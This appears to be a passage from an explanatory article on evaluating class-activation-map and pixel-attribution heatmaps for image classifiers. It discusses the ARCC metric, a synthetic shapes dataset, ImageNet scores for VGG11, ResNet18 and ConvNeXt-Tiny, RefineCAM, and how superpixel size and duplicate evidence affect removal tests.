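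In *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026) drew circles, squares and triangles, filled or empty, on backgrounds from the *Where's Waldo?* picture books. All six classes had the same range of backgrounds, and the networks reached about 99% accuracy on new backgrounds, so the networks must have used the shapes. It is less certain which pixels of a shape they used. A corner may be enough to identify a square, and a network has to respond to the background visible inside an empty circle to recognise it.

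They used the dataset to find out which tests of a heatmap agree with the planted answer. The average drop in confidence, the measure on which Score-CAM had its large lead, agreed least, both on the shapes and on the artificial birds. A heatmap that marks the entire image gets a perfect score on it, because nothing is hidden. Their own measure, ARCC, agreed best on the shapes and about as well as ROAD on the birds:

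$$\text{ARCC} = 3\left(\frac{1}{\text{coherency}} + \frac{1}{1-\text{complexity}} + \frac{1}{\text{ROAD}}\right)^{-1}$$

Coherency is high if the method gives a similar heatmap when it is run again on the image masked by the first heatmap. Complexity is the amount of heat in the heatmap. ROAD here is the network's confidence after removing the least relevant pixels minus its confidence after removing the most relevant ones.

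Domeniconi and colleagues then applied ARCC to 1,000 ImageNet photographs. They computed the activation maps at the end of each network's shallowest stage, where the maps have a fine grid.

| Method | VGG11 | ResNet18 | ConvNeXt-Tiny |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.47 |
| LayerCAM | 0.28 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| Score-CAM | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| LIME | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.18 |
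| DeepLIFT | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.14 |

DeepLIFT scored best on VGG11, and LayerCAM scored best on ResNet18 and ConvNeXt-Tiny. LIME came last on VGG11 and ResNet18 and scored below every activation method on ConvNeXt-Tiny, although it had done well on the artificial birds. The contrast may be partly because ARCC measures more than location. LIME draws new superpixels and random samples when it runs on the masked image, which can lower its coherency even if its first region was right. Scores varied widely between photographs, with standard deviations of up to 0.36 in the table.

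Domeniconi and colleagues' RefineCAM multiplies the activation maps from shallow to deep layers. On ResNet18, it raised LayerCAM's score only from 0.52 to 0.55, but Score-CAM's from 0.37 to 0.54. Multiplying the maps can only remove highlighting, so it can't recover a feature that one of the layers missed.

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues reduced the artificial birds to white silhouettes on black, so removing a part means painting it the ordinary background colour. Their image tests cover six pixel-space methods, including LIME, RISE and integrated gradients, but no activation method, so they don't compare activation regions with superpixels.

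### How region size and duplicate evidence change the order

If a 224 by 224 image is divided into 30 superpixels, each covers 1,673 pixels on average. With 100 superpixels, the average is 502. Each cell of a 7 by 7 grid covers 1,024 pixels. For a region smaller than a cell, CAM has only one score, and interpolation determines the region's exact position. A superpixel of that size can still match the shape of a beak or a wheel, which may be why superpixels led most clearly in the keep test when there were more than 30 of them.

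Over larger areas, CAM has an advantage because its cell scores add up. With a pooled head, they sum to the logit apart from the bias, so the ten highest-scoring cells are also the ten that together contributed most. This isn't true of superpixels scored one at a time. Two superpixels may each give a high logit alone because they show the same evidence, so adding the second gains little. CAM's lead when large parts of the training images were missing is consistent with this, although the scores add up only for cells, not for the pixels beneath them.

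Duplicate evidence in an image can make it harder for a test to separate the methods. In the photographs with random labels, the alteration was the only useful evidence, so a method either found it or did not. On ImageNet, duplicate evidence can keep every method close to chance in a removal test, and the outline of the removed region or the colour that fills it can then be enough to determine how the methods rank.
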